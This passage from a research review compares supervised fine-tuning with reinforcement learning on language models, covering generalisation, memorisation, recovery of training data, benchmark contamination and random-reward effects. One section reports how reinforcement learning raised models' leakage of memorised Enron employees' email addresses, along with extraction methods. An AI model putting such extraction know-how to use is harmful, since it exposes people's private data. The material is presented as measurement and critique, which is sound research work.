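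Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same starting model, questions, batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. This does not show that SFT is better in general, because it had the advantage of training on a larger model's solutions. They also point out that the two methods used different amounts of computation and that GRPO depends heavily on the design of the reward.

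### Equal numbers of training answers

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on many more answers than SFT usually does. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths questions, sampling eight answers to each. A typical SFT run on the same questions would use one correct answer for each, about an eighth as many.

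They created SFT data from two sources, the stronger model Qwen3-14B and the model that GRPO had produced. They then increased the number of answers in stages:

- one correct answer per question, about 15,000 in all;
- as many correct answers to each question as GRPO had sampled, 39,623 in all;
- as many answers of any kind as GRPO had sampled, which added 98,641 wrong ones.

The table gives the average score on twelve tests outside maths, covering subjects such as science, planning and common sense. The starting model scored 33.8 and the GRPO model 43.8.

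| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per question | As many answers as GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% GRPO model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% GRPO model, 90% Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Matching only the correct answers brought SFT to slightly below GRPO, and matching all answers closed the gap. The claim that SFT can do better rests on its score of 44.4 against GRPO's 43.8. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions, so the difference is only about as large as its own standard error. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much results vary between training runs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO 42.5. SFT equalled reinforcement learning in both cases, but the evidence that it did better is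 weak.

The source of the answers matters more for interpreting this result. Every SFT model that came close to GRPO was trained at least partly on the GRPO model's answers. With the same number of answers, all from Qwen3-14B, SFT scored 36.7, about seven points below GRPO. SFT can apparently copy what reinforcement learning has achieved, which is much less surprising than achieving it alone. Hou and colleagues don't include the most informative control, SFT on an equal number of answers from the starting model.

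Part of the gap may also come from answer format. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so guessing should give about 10 per cent. After SFT on single answers from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 on a variant of it, compared with 45.7 and 31.8 after GRPO. Scores so far below chance suggest that the scorer often found no usable answer. These two tests account for nearly three quarters of the SFT model's total deficit relative to the GRPO model. On the other ten tests, the SFT model averaged 41.7 and the GRPO model averaged 44.7.

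Format might also explain why a small share of the GRPO model's answers helped so much. Replacing a tenth of Qwen3-14B's answers with the same number from the GRPO model raised the average score from 36.7 to 41.3. A tenth of the data could be enough to teach a way of presenting answers. Scores for each test in these larger runs would show whether the improvement came mainly from MMLU-Pro.

Hou and colleagues instead emphasise variety. They had another model label the methods in each solution, such as parity arguments or generating functions, and found that larger data sets contained more of the rare ones. A model trained on solutions with only the common methods used rare methods correctly 40 times on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 times for a model trained on ordinary data. This shows that the examples affect which methods a model uses, but it doesn't show how much those methods contribute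 to the average score. Adding wrong answers also helped, even though it made about seven in ten training answers wrong. Wrong answers can contain correct steps, as Hou and colleagues suggest, but a model also learns layout and length from them.

Their mathematical analysis makes reinforcement learning easier than it is in practice. It starts with a tiny model that has no preference among several correct answers and updates it using the exact probability of each one, so the model learns them all equally. In practice, GRPO uses only the answers it samples, and in the earlier example with answers A, B and C, it increased the lead of the correct answer that was already more likely.

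Hou and colleagues found that training on fewer different answers for more passes lowered the general score, even with the same amount of compute. Ren and colleagues seem to have found the opposite: eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8 per cent, with 640 updates each. But Hou and colleagues' full data set already repeats each question eight times with different answers. Repeating questions may help in both studies, and new answers may help more than identical ones.

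### What remains of the advantage

Reinforcement learning may still have an advantage. In the card game, GRPO handled new rules well after training on only one, without needing varied prompts. It also produced the answers that made SFT competitive in the experiments by Hou and colleagues, and a model trained the same way produced the worked reasoning that Lin and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning is therefore a way to obtain good answers for training, even if the SFT loss is as good as the policy gradient for learning from a given set of answers.

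Reinforcement learning also learns more from some questions than from others. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that process both images and text. According to Hou and colleagues, it credits part of RL's advantage to an implicit preference for questions of medium difficulty. GRPO has this preference because it learns nothing from a question when all the answers get the same score. The paper proposes to narrow the gap by filtering SFT data. Similarly, when Hou and colleagues removed the questions that GRPO had never solved, SFT on the remaining 10,000 or so gave better scores outside maths than SFT on the larger set.

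The result from Huan and colleagues is harder to assess, because Ren and colleagues reproduced the weak transfer from short SFT but showed that longer training on good solutions can overcome it. Their SFT needed eight passes over the training data, a capable starting model and a strong teacher. In ordinary use, where one or more of these is missing, reinforcement learning may well transfer better. According to Hou and colleagues' summary, *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) also reports that the advantage of reinforcement learning depends on model size and task difficulty.

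### Whether changing fewer weights helps

If reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning and also copes better with new tasks, the smaller number of changed weights might be the reason.

The evidence for this is mostly correlational. Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, link GRPO's milder weight changes to the strengthening of existing abilities. Hou and colleagues summarise the paper as contrasting this with SFT, which can overwrite earlier skills and do worse outside the training subject. Huan and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning stayed closer to the starting model in their internal activity and outputs. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, attribute SFT's narrowness to the directions of its weight changes. None of these findings rests on a count of changed weights,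 and the training method also differs in each comparison.

To show a causal link, researchers would have to limit the weight changes and keep everything else the same. Lin and colleagues came closest. They ran SFT with an added penalty for moving away from the starting weights $\theta^0$, of the general form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta^0\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In other runs they penalised the KL divergence from the starting model's outputs. Such penalties improved performance under new instructions compared with plain SFT on answers, but less than varied prompts did. They sometimes slightly lowered scores on the original task and on harder versions.

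This supports the idea that staying close to the starting model helps somewhat. It doesn't test whether changing fewer weights helps, because the squared penalty limits the size of changes and not their number. The penalty is a hundred times as large for one change of 0.1 as for a hundred changes of 0.001, so it favours spreading a change over many weights. Rounding in bf16 might then erase some of the small changes, but Lin and colleagues don't report how many, if any, it erased.

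Other results are evidence against a simple link between changing fewer parameters and generalising better to changed tasks. The successful SFT runs by Ren and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, fifty times the rate in Hou and colleagues' GRPO runs, and probably changed a large share of the weights. Tcheng and Zhu's robot arm did worse on other tasks even though they trained only 256 numbers. The guarantee against overfitting for 13-number adapters doesn't cover tasks whose rules have changed.

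For a direct test, experimenters could train copies of the same model on the same answers, allowing 1, 10 or 100 per cent of the weights to change and tuning the learning rate for each. Once the copies reached equal accuracy under the old rule, the experimenters could compare them under a new one. Running the test with both SFT and GRPO would show whether the number of changed weights affects accuracy under the new rule independently of the training method.

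### What a fair comparison would keep equal

A fair comparison needs the same starting model for both methods, since a base model, an instruction-tuned model and one that has already had too much SFT respond differently. It also needs the same questions, the same variety of prompts and the same number of attempts in the test. Both models should write out their reasoning, or both should give only answers. The scorer should separate wrong answers from unreadable ones. Each method needs its own tuned learning rate and enough training to reach similar accuracy on the original task, or the comparison will mix up narrow learning with incomplete learning. Several training runs per method are necessary when the difference is as small as that between 44.4 and 43.8.

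A comparison of the two methods can't hold everything equal. If both train on the same number of answers, reinforcement learning still uses more compute, because the model has to generate its answers during training. If both use the same compute, SFT can make more passes through its data. When the SFT answers come from a model trained with reinforcement learning, anyone choosing between the methods should also count the compute used to train that model. An experiment to find what causes the difference should instead give both methods the same freshly sampled answers and vary only the loss.

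## Whether training data can be recovered after reinforcement learning

A model that performs poorly on changed tasks may still be unable to reproduce the text of its training examples. Reproducing that text matters if the examples are private or expensive to collect. A model is likely to reproduce much less of it after RLVR than after SFT on outside solutions, because in RLVR the model trains on answers it wrote itself.

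Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, nevertheless recovered training text from both kinds of model. They chose two models whose developers had published the training data. They had each model generate text without giving it a question, then searched the published data for the closest match to each output.

### Examples from supervised fine-tuning

The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 13B with supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 examples, then with direct preference optimization and a small amount of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Barbero and colleagues generated 100,000 texts with this model and looked for near-copies of training examples. They scored similarity by how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, with identical texts scoring 1. Hardly any of the generated texts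 passed the usual threshold of 0.9.

The researchers then generated a million texts and compared them using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Far more texts passed this measure's threshold of 0.95, which they chose by inspecting examples. They estimate that character matching finds at most a tenth of what the model has memorised, but they show the results as charts without giving a percentage for either measure. The table describes four matches that passed the embedding threshold.

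| What the model wrote, compared with the closest training example | Character similarity | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The same multiplication problem with different wrong options | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| The same loan problem without the answer options and working | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| A problem about a child's height, with 54 inches instead of 55 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| A list of equations, all different from those in the example | 0.60 or less | 0.95 |

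Character matching is too strict for the loan problem, where the question is almost word for word the same. But the embedding measure is too generous for the equations, because a model that has learned what such exercises look like can write new ones that pass the threshold without having memorised any particular example. Even a less targeted version of the method scored high, averaging 0.857 compared with 0.892 for the main version. Comparing the texts with similar examples that OLMo 2 never trained on would show how many matches occur without memorisation.

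Barbero and colleagues also trained the smaller OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of the generated examples, after processing them with Google's Gemini 2.5. The model scored 78.5 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 73.8 when trained on the original data, but only 50.3 per cent on instruction following, compared with 66.2. The generated text was useful for training, but new examples of the same kind could be as useful as copied ones.

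### Questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero

Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B is the base model Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO on public questions. When Barbero and colleagues generated 100,000 texts with it, the model consistently wrote a question, then reasoning, then an answer. Some of the questions matched training questions word for word. One was to find the quotient of two polynomials, which the model answered correctly. This shows that RL questions can reappear, but the researchers report only "a number of" such copies, without a count or a rate.

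They found this counterintuitive because PPO changes the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answers, not those in the question. SFT also does this when developers leave the question out of the loss, as they usually do. It is therefore nearly as puzzling when an SFT model recites a question as when Open-Reasoner-Zero does, though an SFT model reciting a solution is easy to explain.

Barbero and colleagues computed the probability of each question under Qwen2.5-7B and under Open-Reasoner-Zero to see whether training had made the questions more likely. Many had become more likely, and the probability of some rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. If these figures apply to the prompt used for sampling, such a question would appear about once in 100 billion texts before training and about once in 100,000 after.

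In a further experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 of the questions with a variant of GRPO, then had that model generate a replacement set. A fresh copy of the base model trained on the replacements did about as well as the first model on four maths tests. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because any large set of sensible maths questions might have worked, especially after Gemini had removed the faulty ones.

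### Why the questions may have become more likely

One explanation, which Barbero and colleagues offer as speculation, is that making an answer more likely can accidentally make its question more likely too. After one small step on answer $y$ to question $x$, the log probability of the question is approximately

$$\log P_{\theta'}(x) \approx \log P_\theta(x) + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(x),$$

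where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the dot multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds them up. If the total is positive, the question becomes more likely. This seems plausible for a polynomial and its worked solution, which share symbols and vocabulary.

Their formula describes a step that makes an answer more likely, as in SFT. In reinforcement learning, the last term is also multiplied by the answer's advantage, which is negative for wrong answers. GRPO's advantages sum to zero for each question, so the effects on the question's probability would cancel if right and wrong answers affected it equally. PPO also scores answers relative to a predicted score, so much of the effect should cancel there too.

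Reinforcement learning can also train a model directly on the question's wording. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, observed that models often restate the problem near the start of an answer. If the answer is right, reinforcement learning makes the restatement more likely along with the rest of the answer. But the question is already in the model's context, so the model may only be learning to copy it.

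A third possibility is that training made maths problems in general more likely under the model, including ones it had never trained on. Barbero and colleagues measured only training questions, so they cannot rule this out.

Finally, the base model may already have stored the questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH500, and the model completed 21.2 per cent of the problems exactly. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 per cent. Qwen also completed 4 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME contest. It completed none from the 2025 contest, which was held after the model's release, and none of 100 problems from another new collection. These were all test problems, not the questions used to train Open-Reasoner-Zero, but the training questions were also public, and Qwen's pretraining data could have included many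 of them.

Several of these explanations could be true together. The model could have memorized a question during pretraining, and reinforcement learning could then have made it more likely to write maths problems, including that one. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports a similar release of memorized text, which in that case was private data. Two controls would help to separate the explanations. One is to generate 100,000 texts with Qwen2.5-7B itself, and the other is to measure how the probabilities of comparable unseen questions changed.

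### The 2024 study of code completion

Before these results, the main evidence came from *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024), which suggested that models memorise very little of their RL data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human judgements and use its scores as the reward. The study mainly used Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, and 6,554 Python examples that a larger model had written for the study.

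Pappu and colleagues gave the trained model the start of a training example and compared its continuation with the original. They counted the example as memorised if at most about a tenth of the characters differed and a control model not trained on the example failed to produce the same continuation. The control matters in programming because a model can often guess the next line without having seen it.

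| How the examples entered training | Examples memorised (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 17.6 |
| Reward model, with only the prompts used in RL | 0.9 |
| RL prompts, after 70 passes | Under 0.5 |
| IPO, a method similar to DPO | 18.2 and 19.5 |

The IPO figures come from Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion weights, so that row is not a controlled comparison. The pattern still makes sense, because SFT and IPO put the text of the examples into the loss, while RLHF passes on only a score.

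Text that a model memorised during SFT could often still be recovered after RLHF. Of 319 memorised examples, between 43 and 47 per cent were recoverable, although the paper's abstract says that most were. For invented file paths that looked like personal information, the result depended on the strength of the KL penalty. The model reproduced the paths in 54.8 per cent of completions after SFT, and this rate stayed the same after RLHF with a strong penalty but fell to 12.6 per cent with a weak one.

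The low rate for RL prompts is consistent with the copies from Open-Reasoner-Zero. Pappu and colleagues measured the share of training prompts that a model could complete, whereas Barbero and colleagues looked for any that appeared in a model's output. Half a per cent of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 142,770 questions would be about 700, enough to provide many striking examples.

The training also differed in ways that could affect the rate. The Python examples were new, so the base model could not have memorised them in pretraining. The code study also used a KL penalty during RL, while Open-Reasoner-Zero did not. In the code study, memorisation of RL prompts rose as the penalty became weaker.

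### SFT and RLVR on the same problems

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared SFT and GRPO directly. They chose 128 problems from MATH500 that Qwen2-7B solved sometimes but not always. The training set contained 64 of these and 576 other problems, and the remaining 64 were held back. They trained one copy of the model with SFT on reference solutions and another with GRPO on final answers, using each problem the same number of times in both runs.

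The researchers then tried to tell the training problems from held-out ones by the probability the model assigned to their reference solutions. The table gives the AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training problem looks more familiar than a randomly chosen held-out one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Before | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
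| SFT | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| RLVR | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

RLVR made the reference solutions less likely, but by the same amount for training and held-out problems. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning shifts how a model writes maths in general. Such a shift could also have raised the probabilities of Open-Reasoner-Zero's questions.

Training on a problem still seemed to affect how well the model solved it. With RLVR, accuracy rose from 14.1 to 17.0 per cent on the training problems and fell from 13.2 to 8.8 per cent on the held-out ones. The final gap of 8.2 points is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.8 to 15.9).

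Dai and colleagues measured only the solutions, so their experiment doesn't test whether the model could recite the questions. It also doesn't show that the policy gradient itself prevents memorisation, because rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the SFT loss without training on the reference solutions and would probably leave little trace of them either. The model might instead memorise its own training answers, especially if it made many passes through a small fixed set. The random-code experiment by Tan and colleagues also suggests that what a model can store depends on which answers it trains on.

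### Detecting which problems a model has practised

If reinforcement learning leaves little trace in the probability of a fixed solution, investigators can instead examine the answers the model generates. Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and measured how similar the closest ones were. In models they trained, answers became more alike as training went on, particularly for questions used in training. By the end, about 45 per cent of the training questions had at most two patterns of solution, compared with 22 per cent of unseen questions.

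The detector averaged an AUC of 0.70 across eight models, compared with 0.60 for perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. On Open-Reasoner-Zero, the figures were 0.75 and 0.72. But for the four publicly released models, the training questions and unseen questions came from different sources. Many of the unseen ones were hard contest problems, so differences in style or difficulty could be mistaken for signs of training.

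The other four models provide a better test because they follow a benchmark from *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) that controls which problems enter RL training. On synthetic logic problems, the similarity detector averaged 0.68, while perplexity fell to 0.53, close to chance. Perplexity's apparent success on Open-Reasoner-Zero may therefore have come largely from the choice of questions or from pretraining.

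Rewording the questions barely affected the similarity detector, whose AUC on one model fell from 0.72 to 0.71. The trace seems to lie in how the model solves the problem rather than in a memory of its wording. A model trained on a reasoning model's answers can also pick up the trace, and the detector reached an AUC of 0.76 on one such model.

Investigators can detect training data more accurately if they have the model from before reinforcement learning. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions' success rates and answers on each problem and reached an AUC of about 0.8. Detection was harder when the original model already solved the problem reliably, which leaves reinforcement learning little to change. *LaRA* (2026) looks for traces in a model's internal layers and follows them as training continues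 on known problems.

A detector with an AUC of 0.7 or 0.8 can provide evidence that a developer used a particular collection of problems, but it misclassifies many individual problems. The investigator has to supply the text of each question, so none of these detectors recovers it.

### How much a tiny adapter can store

The size of a very small adapter limits how much training data it can memorise, whatever the training method. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained on GSM8K hold 208 bits in bf16. If the answer to each of the 7,500 training questions were a random number from 0 to 1,023, it would take 10 bits to store. Storing all the answers would take 75,000 bits, about 360 times as much as the adapter can hold.

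A 208-bit adapter can store about 20 answers chosen in advance. It might match a few more by luck, since training can choose among $2^{208}$ adapters. But if the answers are random, even the best adapter is unlikely to get more than about 90 right, compared with about 7 for guessing. The actual GSM8K answers follow from the questions, so a model can get them right without storing any.

The limit disappears quickly as adapters grow. A rank-1 LoRA for an 8-billion-weight model has room for about 6 million bits, 80 times the required amount. In full fine-tuning, even a very sparse update has ample room. If training changed 1 per cent of the weights in a 7.6-billion-weight model, and each changed weight could only move up or down, the directions alone could store 76 million bits. The high sparsity of reinforcement learning updates therefore does not rule out memorisation.

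*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), describes research on SFT in which adapters reduced memorisation but training only a model's output layer carried the highest risk, probably because of overfitting. Output-layer training changes fewer weights than full fine-tuning, so the location of the trainable weights seems to matter as well as their number.

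The 208-bit limit also applies only to what the adapter adds. The frozen model still contains whatever it stored in pretraining, and Qwen2.5-7B could complete a fifth of the MATH500 problems without an adapter. Making a model more likely to recite stored text could take far less information than storing the text, so even a 13-number adapter might be enough to increase recitation.

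## When reinforcement learning brings out what pretraining stored

A model can memorise text in pretraining and still almost never write it. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah found that reinforcement learning can make a model produce such text, even when the text doesn't appear in the training questions. They studied the email addresses of former employees of Enron, an American energy company whose internal emails became public during a federal investigation.

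### Email addresses after training on other facts

The training used GRPO on 1,052 short factual questions about little-known subjects, with full reward for any answer that contained the correct fact. None of the questions involved an email address. Before and after training, Zhang and Mireshghallah asked three models for the addresses of 200 employees. They left out addresses with an obvious pattern, such as first name and surname, because a model could guess those. They worded each request five ways, sampled ten answers to each wording, and counted only exact matches. They also asked the models to list any Enron addresses they could.

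| Model | Addresses recalled before (%) | After (%) | Real addresses listed before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 5.0 | 13.5 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5 | 37.0 | 50 | 83 |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, recalled 31 of the 200 addresses before training and 74 afterwards. Training started in each case from the released chat model, not the pretrained model. The figures after training are somewhat high because they come from the saved version with the highest recall in a run with a single random seed.

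The models don't seem to have invented the addresses. Recall stayed at zero for 100 fictional employees with made-up addresses, and both before and after training, about 82 per cent of the addresses DeepSeek listed were real. But the made-up addresses contained arbitrary two-digit numbers, so they were harder to guess than a real address built from a nickname. Fictional addresses with the same structure as the real ones would have been a stricter control.

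Refusals fell by about five points in both Qwen models, which may account for part of their increase in leakage. DeepSeek refused 8.8 per cent of the time both before and after training. Accuracy on 60 general-knowledge questions did not trend downward, so a developer who checked only refusals and general ability would probably miss the leak.

The paper describes the training data as free of personal information, but its example is a question about someone's date of birth. Rewarding a model for recalling details about obscure people is closer to asking for their addresses than the paper suggests. Training on maths problems instead would show whether reinforcement learning has this effect more generally.

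### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

The leakage study has no SFT run. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared RL with SFT using ordinary facts. They collected questions that Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly in three separate runs, and used a large body of public text to estimate how often each fact had appeared in pretraining. They trained the model on facts that had probably never appeared, then tested it on different kinds of facts that had appeared often.

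| Training | Source of the answers | Test facts recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Supplied correct answers | 0.96 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Own answers, sampled once | 2.40 |
| Repeated rejection sampling | Own answers, sampled anew for each batch | 9.62 |
| GRPO | Own answers, sampled once | 3.37 |
| GRPO | Own answers, sampled anew for each pass | 7.69 |
| GRPO | Own answers, sampled anew for each update | 10.1 |

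The important factor was how recently the model had produced the answers it was trained on. Repeated rejection sampling did about as well as GRPO, even though it doesn't train on wrong answers. One likely reason is that the model usually failed the training questions, so a single round of sampling produced few correct answers to train on. As the model improved, later rounds could produce more.

Supervised fine-tuning can also bring out text stored in pretraining when the training task resembles that text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to expand plot summaries reproduced text from books by writers who were not in the fine-tuning data. For the novel *Gone Girl*, a measure of verbatim recall rose from 6.2 to about 35 in models from three developers.

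### Why a small change can have a large effect

Zhang and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning teaches a model to search its memory better but adds no new facts. For example, to find out what medical code 57.95 means, a reasoning model may recall the chapter, then the codes from 57.0 to 57.99, then the procedure. DeepSeek-V3 scored 23.7 points below DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, on such questions. When the prompt told both models to work through the hierarchy, the gap shrank to 7.5 points, so V3 must already have stored many of the facts.

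This explanation fits email addresses less well because they have no hierarchy to work through. Training on obscure facts may simply reward a model for giving specific answers instead of vague ones, and that habit could carry over to addresses.

Either way, the change in probability can be modest. If every address had the same probability $p$ of appearing in one answer, the chance of finding it in ten answers would be

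$$1-(1-p)^{10}.$$

DeepSeek's rise from 15.5 to 37.0 per cent would then require $p$ to rise only from 1.7 to 4.5 per cent. For that, an address's score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, would have to rise by about 1 relative to the alternatives. One general change that favours specific, remembered answers could produce this increase for every address at once.

Zhang and Mireshghallah used LoRA at rank 32, which can mean training nearly 100 million parameters for a model with 8 billion weights, so the experiment doesn't show how few trained parameters are enough.

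### Test problems that Qwen had seen before

Stored text can also raise benchmark scores. Wu and colleagues tested whether models could complete truncated test problems word for word, and whether they could give the right answer without seeing the rest of the question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did even better at the first task than the general Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives results for MATH500.

| Share of the problem shown (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the problem (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the right answer (%) | Llama-3.1-8B completes the problem (%) |
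|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65.8 | 63.8 | 17.8 |
| 60 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 39.2 | 41.2 | 0.6 |

The Qwen model scored 72.2 per cent when given the whole question, and more than half of that when given only 40 per cent of each problem. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection, it completed none of the 100 problems from their first 60 per cent and answered two correctly. The later Qwen3 base models also showed contamination. The 14-billion-weight version completed 43.6 per cent of MATH500 problems from their first 60 per cent.

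### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Contamination may explain why a model's math score can improve even when it is trained with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, reports that Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped Qwen, as did rewards for matching a common wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved little or got worse. Part of Qwen's gain probably came from the prompt format. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen scored 72.2 per cent with a plain prompt but only 50.6 per cent with the official chat template. This 21.6-point difference is close to the gain from random rewards, so training may largely have taught the model to handle the template.

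To rule out memorization, the group wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5-step and 10-step problems from this set, which they called RandomCalculation. Because the answers often have many decimals, the reward for correct answers gave partial credit for close ones. With this reward, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

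This supports the contamination explanation but doesn't rule out others. RandomCalculation also differs from MATH500 because it contains only bare calculations. The model may not have learned a better way to do these in pretraining, in which case random rewards would have had nothing to bring out. New word problems would make a closer comparison.

Clipping can make random rewards change a model in a consistent direction, even though their advantages average zero. Suppose clipping limits a token's probability to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its earlier value. If the probability started at 0.5, clipping pushes it back whenever it leaves the range of 0.4 to 0.6, so it stays roughly within that range. If it started at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, so on average clipping pushes the probability up. Wu and colleagues argue that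 this strengthens memorised answers, whose tokens already have high probabilities.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful signal, and they report that random rewards also improve Llama and QwQ models. QwQ comes from Alibaba, like Qwen, so the Llama gains are more important evidence that contamination is not the only cause. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found such gains in Llama on only two types of task and argues that the gains depend on how well the model already fits the task.

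Studies of the models' internals don't settle the question either. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training Qwen with wrong rewards made MATH500 answers more predictable to the model, even as the full text became less predictable. Llama and OLMo showed no such split. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20 by copying internal values from the trained model into the original. But they treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, including any that improved because of better formatting.

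Random rewards probably strengthen whatever useful behaviour a model can already produce, which may be recall, a better format or a familiar method. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a similar explanation. In its experiments, OLMo, Qwen and Llama models trained with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens, and for all three the results depended sharply on whether a maths instruction came with the questions.

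### What contamination means for small adapters

Many of the adapter experiments on Qwen used MATH500, AMC or AIME 2024, and all three show signs of contamination. If a small adapter matches full fine-tuning on these tests, both may have learned to use the right format and draw on stored solutions. In that case, equal scores are weak evidence of how many parameters it takes to learn a new way of reasoning. This applies to the 13-parameter adapter's results on competition problems. Its GSM8K result is harder to judge because Wu and colleagues didn't check that test for contamination.

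Llama provides better evidence because Llama-3.1-8B could complete few MATH500 problems from memory. Thinking Machines Lab found that a rank-1 adapter for this model matched full fine-tuning on MATH, and recall is unlikely to explain that result. Llama also needed about ten times as many TinyLoRA parameters as Qwen. This would be expected if Qwen had more stored solutions to bring out, but Qwen's better arithmetic could also explain the difference. On RandomCalculation, Llama never surpassed the best of its 16 initial attempts, even with correct rewards. Training TinyLoRA on RandomCalculation would test whether a few parameters can improve calculation without help from memorised problems.

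### New abilities or better odds

Even on problems a model has never seen, RLVR might only make the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average accuracy has risen from 16 to 45 per cent. But with 128 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92 per cent chance of solving B at least once, giving a pass@128 of about 96 per cent. The trained model could reach only 50 per cent, because it never solves B.

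Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models on maths, and in other models on programming and problems that include images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. But a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts.

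These results may partly reflect contamination, because a base model given many attempts has more chances to recall an answer it may have seen in training. The researchers checked the reasoning behind some rare successes by hand and found most of it valid, but a memorised solution would also pass that check. Memory is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the results were similar for Llama and for programming. The researchers leave open whether much longer training could take a model beyond its starting abilities.

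Several papers from 2026 argue that RLVR can enable a model to solve problems that its base model cannot. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall in pass@k to too much practice on problems the model can already solve. In its experiments, training only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times also became solvable. This second result is weaker evidence, because a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 77 per cent of the time. The base model might have solved some of these problems with more attempts.

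*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that training makes long solutions possible by improving single steps. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The model can now solve a problem that it was unlikely to solve before in any realistic number of attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

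Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as new. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that standard training can't reach an answer whose initial probability is exactly zero. Language models give every token some probability, so in principle this limit rules out almost no answers, but an answer that never appears in the samples can't earn a reward.

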